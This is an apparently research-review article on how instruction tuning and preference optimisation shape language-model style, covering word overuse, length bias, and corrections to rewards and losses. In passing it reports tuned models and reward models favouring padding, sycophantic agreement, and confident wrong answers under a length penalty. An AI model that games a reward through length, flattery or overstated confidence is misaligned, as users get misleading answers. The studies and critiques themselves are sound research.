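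Suppose a chatbot writes "Overwatering causes deterioration of the roots, depriving the plant of oxygen" instead of "If you water it too much, the roots rot and it can't breathe." The formal version has a noun made from a verb ("deterioration") and no pronouns or contractions, so it would score as more informational.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured 66 of Biber's features without combining them into dimensions. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each of 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to film scripts, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then compared each model's text with what the human author wrote next. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows some of the largest differences for GPT-4o, with invented examples.

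| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The plant droops, losing its leaves" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That it survived is a surprise" | 2.6 times |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "deterioration" | 2.1 times |
| Coordinated words or phrases | "warm and sunny" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that doesn't name who acted | "The pot was moved" | About half |

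The tuned Llama models overused the same four constructions as GPT-4o, while the base models used them at rates much closer to human rates. Model size made little difference. A simple classifier could usually tell a tuned model's text from human text more than 90% of the time, but only about 75% of the time for the base models.

Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Llama 3 70B Instruct used "palpable" 47 times as often. The base models' most overused words seem more accidental. For example, Llama 3 8B overused "Deborah" mainly because one text repeated the name 308 times.

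Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on contemporary British writing and placed each text on Biber's six dimensions. Most models wrote more informational text than the human authors. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human style, differing from it on average about as much as the first and second halves of the human texts differed from each other. The tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those texts all had similar scores.

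Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from the prompts. Base models continued the text without being told to, while tuned models needed an instruction, and instructions can change style a great deal. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short instruction.

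Both studies indicate that tuning makes a model's style less like that of the human text it is continuing. Neither can show which stage is responsible, and Reinhart and colleagues point out that the companies don't document their tuning well enough for outsiders to work it out.

### Words that tuning promotes

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence that human preferences lead models to overuse words such as "delve". To find out which words tuning promotes, they first took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were common, and had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue each one from its midpoint. Each version produced more than two million words.

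| Word | Base, per million words | Tuned, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used all but one of them more often than the human writers too. The exact ratios are unreliable for the rarest words, because a rate of 0.6 per million words amounts to one or two occurrences in the whole sample. "Radar" is on the list only because a few abstracts were about radar and the tuned model kept to the topic.

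Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text with more of these words. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "realm", and gave each remaining version a score that rose with every promoted word it contained:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{f_{\text{tuned}}(w_i)}{f_{\text{base}}(w_i)} - 1\right)$$

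Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the version's $n$ words, and $f$ is how often the tuned or base model uses that word. The researchers chose 30 pairs of versions with large differences in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, but their lengths were almost the same (105 and 104 words).

The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, because companies often hire raters there, and excluded nearly half of them for failing attention checks or answering too fast. The rest made 4,039 choices and picked the version with more promoted words 52.4% of the time, which is significantly different from 50% (chi-square test).

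That test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 choices and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave an average preference of 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2, which they report as highly significant. But that z-value compares the preference with zero, and chance is 0.5. The z-value implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.55. The experiment therefore suggests that people prefer these words, but doesn't establish it.

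Pairs where the high-scoring version contained "nuanced" were an exception. People chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact, and suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, which would mean that people reward such words only when they don't notice them.

### How much a 52.4% preference can explain

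Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to matter. But training can enlarge it, as it does with a small preference for length. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing one kind of text 52.4% of the time corresponds to a difference in reward of

$$\log\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the preferred kind of text by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6. If half of the SFT model's answers were rich in promoted words, 72% of the tuned model's answers would be.

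This is a large effect for such a weak preference, but it is much smaller than the changes in the word list. "Underscore" became 29 times as common. To produce that increase from the same preference, developers would need a $\beta$ of just under 0.03, or four rounds of training with $\beta = 0.1$, each starting from the previous round's model. The 52.4% figure is the preference for a whole abstract full of promoted words, so the preference for any one of them is presumably weaker.

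Something else probably contributed. A reward model could have exaggerated the preference, or Meta's raters could have preferred these words more strongly than the people in the experiment did. SFT could also have taught the model the words directly, if the example answers already overused them. Juzek and Ward consider SFT an unlikely cause because nobody has linked it to overused words, but comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't rule it out.

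### Separating SFT from preference optimisation

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has to choose from as it writes. They call this number the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right), \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ comes at position $t$. $H_t$ is the entropy at that position, which measures how uncertain the choice of token is. If the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, $B$ would be 4. If one token had a probability of 90% and another had 10% at every position, $B$ would be about 1.4.

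Base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned versions. In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, SFT lowered the branching factor more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3% versus 20.5%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter model (14.9% versus 25.6%).

The SFT data can't explain this difference, because both models used the same mixture of 939,104 prompts, according to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The preference data did differ, because the developers built a separate set for each model size, including answers from SFT models of that size. The amount of data used in a stage doesn't reliably predict its effect either. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) puts the DPO stage at 378,000 examples, less than half as many as the SFT stage, yet DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter model. Because there was only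 one training run at each size, the reversal could reflect the models' size, their training settings or chance.

The branching factor is also an indirect measure of style, because it reflects how many ways a model can continue a text, but not whether those continuations are warm, formal or full of participial clauses. It also usually falls as an answer goes on, so if DPO lengthens answers, their average branching factor can drop even when the model has as many options at each position as before.

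Much of the narrowing may come from a change in how answers begin. When Yang and colleagues started a base model's answer with a few words typical of an assistant, such as "Sure", its branching factor dropped quickly. They conclude that tuning mostly steers a model towards ways of writing it had already learned in pretraining. This would help explain why the stage that contributes more can vary, since either stage could teach a model to open its answers like an assistant.

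The choice of preference method seems to matter less. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports a branching factor of 2.35 for SFT and nearly equal values for the two preference methods, 2.17 for DPO and 2.19 for PPO.

A more controlled approach is to take one base model and run each stage on known data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They compared SFT alone with PPO, DPO and three other preference methods. To judge variety, they took 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and measured variety of wording (corrected for length), variety of meaning, and how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another.

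Some of their models learned from a larger model, whose answers served both as the SFT examples and as the chosen answers in the preference pairs. These models did better on new kinds of text, but their answers became much more alike. SFT alone gave most of the benefit. After SFT, a language-model judge preferred Llama's summaries of news articles to the human ones 83% of the time, and adding DPO lowered this to 79%.

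The larger model's answers were in the data for both stages, so its style could have entered through either. The same is true of public recipes that use stronger models at both stages. The same team's study of public Olmo 3 checkpoints also suggests that the data matters, since DPO removed far more variety from one lineage than from the other.

### A study that finds no effect of tuning

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that tuning does not cause the typical AI style. The study had 13 models write 1,000 texts each in response to 15 essay prompts, such as one about the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. It counted 24 features, including headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large collection of mostly web text. The table gives the average ratio over the features for four pairs of base and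 tuned models.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

Three of the four averages more than doubled, though none of the changes is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that tuning has no effect on these features, but a non-significant result isn't evidence of no effect when the test has little power.

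The test has little power because one or two features dominate each average. The tuned OLMo model used headings 2,097 times as often as its comparison text, and this ratio accounts for more than 80% of the model's average. The ratio is so large partly because headings were about 800 times rarer in that text than in the one used for the Llama and Mistral models. Measured against the Llama and Mistral text, the ratio would be only about 2.6. The one decrease in the table also depends largely on one phrase, "delve into", which makes up about 60% of the Llama 3.1 8B base model's average.

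The pairs don't isolate preference optimisation either. The study describes only the two Llama models as given preference training on top of instruction tuning, but the OLMo 2 recipe also includes DPO. The Mistral pair isn't matched, because it compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

Mahapatra's explanation for the base models' high scores is more convincing. Essays contain more headings and more phrases like "in conclusion" than the average web page, so a model that answers an essay prompt will seem to overuse these features even if it writes exactly as a human essayist would. This is a good reason to compare models with human text of the same kind, as Reinhart and colleagues did.

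The Llama 3.1 8B base model used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the comparison text, the highest ratio of any model in the study, tuned or not. Milička and colleagues note that recent base models may have learned from text that other language models wrote. If so, some of the style that tuning gave earlier chatbots is now learned in pretraining, and comparing base and tuned models would underestimate the effect of tuning.

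### A habit that grows at each stage but stays rare

The Mandarin study, *Not X, but When*, tracked one sentence pattern through several stages of training. The pattern rejects one idea in order to assert another, as in "the problem is not the water but the soil". It was common in commercial models and rare in most open checkpoints, but it became more frequent at all seven training steps the researchers could measure, which included SFT and DPO. The table gives the increase in uses per 10,000 characters, on prompts that both checkpoints in a pair answered.

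| Model family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | |
| Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | |

In the two families with a DPO checkpoint, DPO added more than SFT did. But SFT had about as large an effect in MiMo and InternLM2 as DPO had in the other two, so the habit doesn't come from one stage alone. Some of the increases are also uncertain. OLMo 2's increase at the SFT step becomes a decrease if cut-off answers are left out, and a few very repetitive answers account for much of MiMo's increase.

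All the increases are small. An extra 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters is about one extra use per 65,000. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, SFT and DPO together added at most 0.2, whereas the commercial models ranged from 1.1 to 3.1 on the same measure. The open recipes therefore can't account for most of the usage in commercial models.

The researchers also searched the public preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Chosen answers contained the pattern 15% more often than rejected ones in the Tülu 3 data and 26% more often in the OLMo 2 data. But the pattern was extremely rare. In the Tülu 3 data, it appeared in 86 of about 272,000 chosen answers and 75 of the same number of rejected ones. After the researchers adjusted for length and the share of Chinese characters, neither dataset showed a clear difference. The increase at the DPO step is therefore unlikely to come from a direct preference for this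 pattern in the data. DPO may have encouraged a more emphatic style in general, which includes the pattern.

A reward model could have a stronger effect. Three of the five that the researchers tested usually scored an answer higher when it contained the pattern than when the same sentence put the assertion before the rejection. This held even when a separate grader rated the two versions equally good. Training against such a reward model could make the pattern much more common, but the study has no matched checkpoints from a commercial model to show that this happened.

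To settle the question, the researchers propose starting several training runs from the same SFT model, editing the pattern in or out of the preference pairs, and keeping everything else the same. Any consistent difference between the resulting models would come from the edits.

### Do different raters leave different styles?

Changing who supplies the preferences is another way to test whether the data shape the style. Juzek and Ward note that follow-up research has not supported some commentators' suggestion that chatbots use words like "delve" because those words are common in the English of African raters.

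Researchers tested the general idea in a small experiment. They used DPO to train two copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, one on about 600 preference pairs from American participants in PRISM and the other on as many pairs from British participants. All the pairs came from conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. The two models answered 30 neutral prompts several times, for a total of 290 answers, and the researchers compared 22 features of style.

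Only three of the 22 features differed reliably. The American-trained model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained model used more question marks. The largest difference was in colons (Cohen's $d$ = 0.27). If the counts followed a normal distribution, a random answer from the American-trained model would have more colons than one from the British-trained model about 57% of the time. A classifier that used all 22 features identified the right model 52.7% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 46% to 61% across different parts of the data, so it did no better than guessing.

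Even the three differences may have nothing to do with nationality. With 22 comparisons, about one would look reliable by chance, and there was only one model per country, so variation between training runs could explain the others. On the other hand, 600 pairs may be too few for a model to learn a difference in taste, especially since the answers in PRISM were short. A better test would train several models for each country on much larger sets of preferences, and check whether models from different countries differ more than models from the same country.

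## Can length and style be corrected without creating another bias?

Developers who want better answers without longer ones can change the training loss, the reward model or the way they compare finished models. Many of these corrections reduce the effect of length. Few studies have checked for other changes, and several of those found unwanted ones.

### Changing the loss

DPO's implied score is a sum over tokens, so length affects it directly. Park and colleagues counter this by adding the difference in length to the loss for each pair:

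$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c)-s_\theta(x,y_r)+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big)$$

The positive number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length correction. The correction discourages longer answers, even though it has a plus sign. It raises the predicted probability that the longer answer wins, so the model learns less from pairs where the longer answer wins and more from pairs where the shorter one wins.

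Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with an average per token. They also dropped the reference model and added a margin $\gamma$ by which the chosen answer should lead:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Liu and colleagues kept DPO's loss but gave less weight to the tokens by which one answer exceeds the other. With $L$ as the length of the shorter answer, their score is

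$$\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ell_t+\kappa\sum_{t=L+1}^{|y|}\ell_t\right],$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$, as before, and $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\kappa=0$ ignores the excess tokens.

Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and the other has 200. The reference model gives every token a log-probability of −1.02 and the model in training gives it −1.00, so each token's log-ratio is 0.02. The table uses $\beta=0.1$ for all methods except SimPO, where $\beta$ makes no difference because the two answers have the same average log-probability. The update weight measures how strongly the loss pushes the two answers' probabilities apart.

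| Loss | Longer answer's lead | Update weight if the longer answer is chosen | Update weight if the shorter answer is chosen | Weight of all tokens, long to short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 200 to 100 |
| Park and colleagues, $\alpha=0.01$ | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 200 to 100 |
| SimPO, without the margin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| Liu and colleagues, $\kappa=0.5$ | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 150 to 100 |

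Park and colleagues' term changes how much the model learns from the whole pair, but the longer answer still contributes twice as many tokens to the update. The other two methods change that balance, but SimPO's average log-probability doesn't penalise padding. If a 100-token answer averages −1.00 per token, adding 50 very predictable tokens at −0.20 raises its average to −0.73.

### What the changed losses do to length and quality

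Park and colleagues' models wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model, but stayed much closer to its length than ordinary DPO did. At the same $\beta$, the length term slightly raised win rates judged by GPT-4 on conversations and slightly lowered them on summaries, and the researchers considered neither change significant. With the length term, they could use a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model without getting long answers. Their best results came from comparing these runs with runs of similar length that used a strong penalty alone, where win rates were close to 20% better on conversations and 15% better on summaries with the length term.

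Lamparth and colleagues read the same results less favourably. In the summary runs with the smallest $\beta$, the length term lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%, a drop they estimate is significant. Length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in implied scores in 11 of the 12 runs with a length term. They also cite a separate test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, in which the term shortened answers without improving the length-controlled win rate.

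Liu and colleagues report answers 10 to 40% shorter than those from ordinary DPO, with equal or better scores in most comparisons. The effect of averaging over tokens is harder to isolate in SimPO, because SimPO also removes the reference model. Lamparth and colleagues could not determine the separate effect of averaging on quality from the published comparisons, and note that a later team failed to reproduce SimPO's results.

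### Estimating the bias from the votes

A developer using Park and colleagues' method has to choose $\alpha$. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate the strength of the correction during training instead. They assume that annotator $k$ prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_1)-s_\theta(x,y_2)+\theta_k(\delta_1-\delta_2)\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has a feature that the developer has declared irrelevant and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias towards that feature. For length, an answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. A simpler version uses one $\theta$ for all annotators. In the example pair, a $\theta$ of 0.8 raises the longer answer's lead from 0.2 to 1.0, and the update weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The effect is close to that of Park and colleagues' term, but the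 size of the correction is estimated from the data.

We can't tell from the votes how much of a shared preference is bias, though. If every $\theta_k$ falls by 1 and the true value of a long answer rises by 1, the model predicts the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine only the differences between annotators. By default, their training keeps the feature about as common as in the reference model, but a developer can set another target. Someone still has to decide how much length is useful, whether they keep the default or change it.

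They tested the method on MultiPref, with 30,847 judgements by 227 people. They measured answer length and how much better a model's implied score predicts people's choices when the two answers differ in length than when they don't. A difference near zero suggests the score no longer relies on length, and a negative difference suggests overcorrection. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last row shows the method of Lu and colleagues, which samples equal numbers of tokens from both answers.

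| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (SFT) | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one shared $\theta$ | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| Park and colleagues, $\alpha=0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| Lu and colleagues | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of DPO's added length, and Park and colleagues' term removed 77 to 89%. Ferrara and colleagues prefer BA-DPO's smaller reduction because of the gap. The experiment can't show whether the remaining extra text is useful, because the reward model used to measure quality tended to give longer answers higher scores.

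BA-DPO worked better on a bias whose size was known. Ferrara and colleagues signed each answer with a first name and simulated annotators who favoured some names. The small reference model signed with a woman's name about half the time. DPO raised this to 96%, while BA-DPO kept it at 54 to 55%. But BA-DPO corrects only declared features. When the researchers declared one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the model.

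A stronger length term also had the side effect of increasing Markdown formatting. At $\alpha=0.02$, the value Ferrara and colleagues take from the published method, the small model's answers fell sharply to 138 tokens. The length-adjusted share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% in the reference model.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired reward models by training them further on new pairs. *One Bias After Another* edits a reward model's internal activity instead, with no retraining. For length, the procedure is as follows:

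1. Collect correct answers to maths questions, and write a wordier version of each. The originals averaged 171 words and the wordy versions 477.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record its final-layer activity, the list of numbers from which it computes the score.
3. Average the lists for the wordy answers, subtract the average for the concise ones, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that separates wordy from concise answers.
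4. When the model scores a new answer with activity $h$, remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - a\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $a=1$, the edit removes that part entirely. If the activity had only two numbers, with $h=(3,4)$ and $p=(1,0)$, the result would be $(0,4)$, and the score could no longer depend on the first number.

The edit narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers both in the older reward model, which favoured wordy answers, and in newer ones that penalised them. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and the edit made this drop smaller. Bias towards answers in particular positions, such as option A, shrank clearly in three of the five models.

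An edit that removes too much can harm a reward model. One test measured how strongly a reward model's preference for high over low stated confidence correlated with the answer being correct. At full strength, the edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

Sycophancy was harder to correct with this edit. When a user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models favoured the user's answer 24 to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour the user's answer when it was right. Agreement is often useful, so a reward model may not represent harmful agreement separately. A weak preference for or against text typical of particular language models also persisted. It accounted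 for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average, but 4 to 16% for some models.

The edits had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the average fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. In Lamparth and colleagues' breakdown, the older model accounts for all of this gain, rising from 32.8% to 36.4%. *One Bias After Another* did not include training a language model against the edited reward models, so the edits' effect on drift remains unknown.

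### Adjusting the evaluation

If judges favour long answers, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest win rate will tend to pick a wordy one. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjust the win rate with a regression. In simplified notation, the chance that a model beats the comparison model on prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\left(q+b\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right)+c\,h_x\right).$$

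Here $q$ is the model's general advantage, $\Delta_x$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of these length differences, $h_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $c$ is how much difficulty affects the model's advantage. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a huge difference in length counts little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, the method sets $\Delta_x$ to zero and averages the predicted win rate over all prompts.

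For example, with $q=0$, $b=0.6$ and no difficulty term, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer wins 61% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does style matter?*, describe a similar correction for human votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. They add differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots. For length, the difference is

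$$\frac{|y_A|-|y_B|}{|y_A|+|y_B|},$$

which they then standardise. It is 0.33 for answers of 200 and 100 tokens, but only 0.05 for answers of 1,100 and 1,000. The ranking uses what remains of each model's advantage after the adjustment.

Both corrections remove the part of a model's success that is associated with length, even if longer answers win because they contain more useful facts. Arena's correction also applies one average effect of length to many kinds of request, although Fradkin and colleagues found that the preference for length depends on the request. A low adjusted score can therefore mean either that a model pads its answers or that it gives useful detail.

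Arena has applied style control to its main text ranking by default since 2025. *One Bias After Another* and Lamparth and colleagues both still report length-controlled win rates in 2026. These win rates only partly correct for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Neither Arena's ranking nor the length-controlled win rate measures whether a model has become more sycophantic or overconfident.

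### When one correction changes something else

Lamparth and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) that removing one bias from a reward can push training towards others. Their main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against a recent reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

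$$\tilde R(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

With $\lambda=8$, the penalty is 8 points per 100 tokens. The researchers trained four models at each of three penalty strengths and tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where a model writes its own answer and states how likely that answer is to be right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
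|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strong penalty shortened answers and left MMLU scores unchanged, but the models got more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must be responsible. There was no clear change in sycophancy (last row).

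The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in the gap between them comes from wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change, or whether the penalised models refused more questions. Trivia accuracy also varied a lot across the four runs at $\lambda=8$, with a 95% interval of 29 to 52%.

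The strength of the penalty matters too. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because training cut them off at 256. The weaker penalty brought them back to about their original length, with no clearly significant loss of accuracy. The clear damage came from pushing answers well below their original length. This fits the results of Li and colleagues (2026), whose Qwen3 models kept their scores when training held answers near their starting length. However, results from one small model and one reward model aren't enough to establish a safe limit.

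### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Training, however, acts on the answers that the language model itself writes, where length may go with different features. Lamparth and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the features follow a normal distribution. If the reward model gives length a weight of $g$, removing that weight changes the average of another feature $j$ by

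$$\Delta_j=-\frac{g\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{length},j)}{\beta},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the covariance among the reference model's answers. Suppose shorter answers tend to sound slightly more confident, with a covariance of −0.05. With $g=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, confidence then rises by 0.5. If length goes with quality in the reference model's answers, quality falls.

The researchers use this case to prove that one reward model, with the same results on a fixed test, can lead to a clean success, an improvement with side effects, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection, depending on the reference model. Measuring quality and the other unwanted features in the tuned models' own answers would distinguish these outcomes, but knowing the true quality of every test answer would not.

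In this simplified case, the reward for confidence is the same before and after the correction. Confidence rises because the reward for length had been keeping it lower, so saying that pressure moves is slightly misleading. The definition of substitution is also broad. It covers any change in another unwanted feature when quality fails to improve, even a decrease, as in the proof's example.

A second experiment shows that a correction can do well on a fixed test without reducing length bias in actual selection. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among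 answers to the same prompt, which reward models are used to choose between. After the correction, four of the five models favoured shorter answers to general requests, and all five favoured longer answers to maths problems.

When these reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the length-controlled win rate changed by less than two points in every case, falling in two, rising in two and hardly changing in one. In one of the cases where it fell, accuracy on maths problems also dropped, from 71.5% to 67.9%. Editing out the length direction, as in *One Bias After Another*, worked better, reducing the correlation within prompts for all five models and raising the win rate for four.

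Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, though two of these did so only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve of the others reported better quality but did not measure enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. None measured confidence in the tuned models' answers. The evidence is therefore too incomplete to show that most corrections fail.

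### Requesting one style changes others

Styles also change together when a user or developer asks for only one. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 style words that researchers often put in chatbot instructions, such as "friendly", "professional" and "helpful". They asked eight models to answer messages in each style and compared the results with neutral answers. Every request included the same target length, so length explains little of the difference. A language model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given style.

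Asking for friendliness made answers to everyday messages less professional in six of the eight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found the friendly answer more professional in 37.6% of 500 comparisons, where no effect would give 50%. Across all pairs of different styles, asking for one changed the result for the other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Asking for helpfulness made everyday answers more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing style made them less helpful.

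Cho and colleagues then tried to undo selected side effects. Most of these attempts aimed to restore a suppressed style, and a few aimed to reduce one that had grown. The table gives average changes in percentage points. The first row covers eight models, and the other rows cover only the six with open weights.

| Repair | Change in the side effect, in the intended direction | Change in the requested style |
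|---|---|---|
| Naming both styles in the instruction | +28.5 | −13.5 |
| Adding a steering vector | +19.2 | −21.9 |
| DPO | +29.8 | −26.9 |
| SFT | +26.6 | −22.1 |

Every repair weakened the requested style on average. DPO reduced the side effects most but also weakened the style most, while a plain instruction reduced them almost as much and weakened the style half as much. In one model's friendly answers, words like "wonderful" and "lovely" appeared alongside reassurance and offers of help. Toning these down made the answers more professional but less friendly. Some trade-offs may therefore be part of the styles themselves, at least as this judge rated them.

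These experiments changed one instruction at a time, so they don't show that correcting a reward would have the same side effects. But they suggest that it is risky to measure only the style a developer meant to change, because a correction that reduces warmth, for instance, could also make answers more formal or less helpful.

### Could a LIWC profile reveal a substitution?

Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in a tuned model's own answers, before and after a correction. A broad LIWC profile could add many features to these measurements with little extra work. This is an inference from how LIWC works, and none of the studies described here tested it.

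A researcher could adapt the before-and-after test for LIWC by tuning one SFT model twice, with and without the correction, and comparing the two tuned models. If a length penalty halved the rate of tentative words such as "perhaps" while words of certainty became more common, that would suggest the model shortens its answers by dropping caveats. A rise in positive emotion words and "you" might point to added warmth. Because LIWC covers many categories, it could also detect a change that nobody had thought to test for.

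A LIWC score would still only be a reason to read the text more closely. Cutting neutral text can raise the percentage of emotion words, and LIWC could count "sure" as a certainty word even in "I'm not entirely sure".

Some substitutions would not show up in the LIWC profile. Researchers usually strip out Markdown before scoring, so the profile would not include the extra formatting that appeared when Ferrara and colleagues used their strongest length term. Counting headings, lists and bold text separately would measure it.

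LIWC can't check facts. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differ only in the name of a city, so LIWC would probably score them alike. It would also score "I am 80% certain" and "I am 84% certain" almost identically. It could therefore have missed both the drop in trivia accuracy and the rise in stated confidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Sycophancy can be just as hard to detect, because "Yes, that's right" is a bad reply only when the user's claim is false. Detecting these changes requires questions with known answers, some of which include a wrong suggestion from the user.
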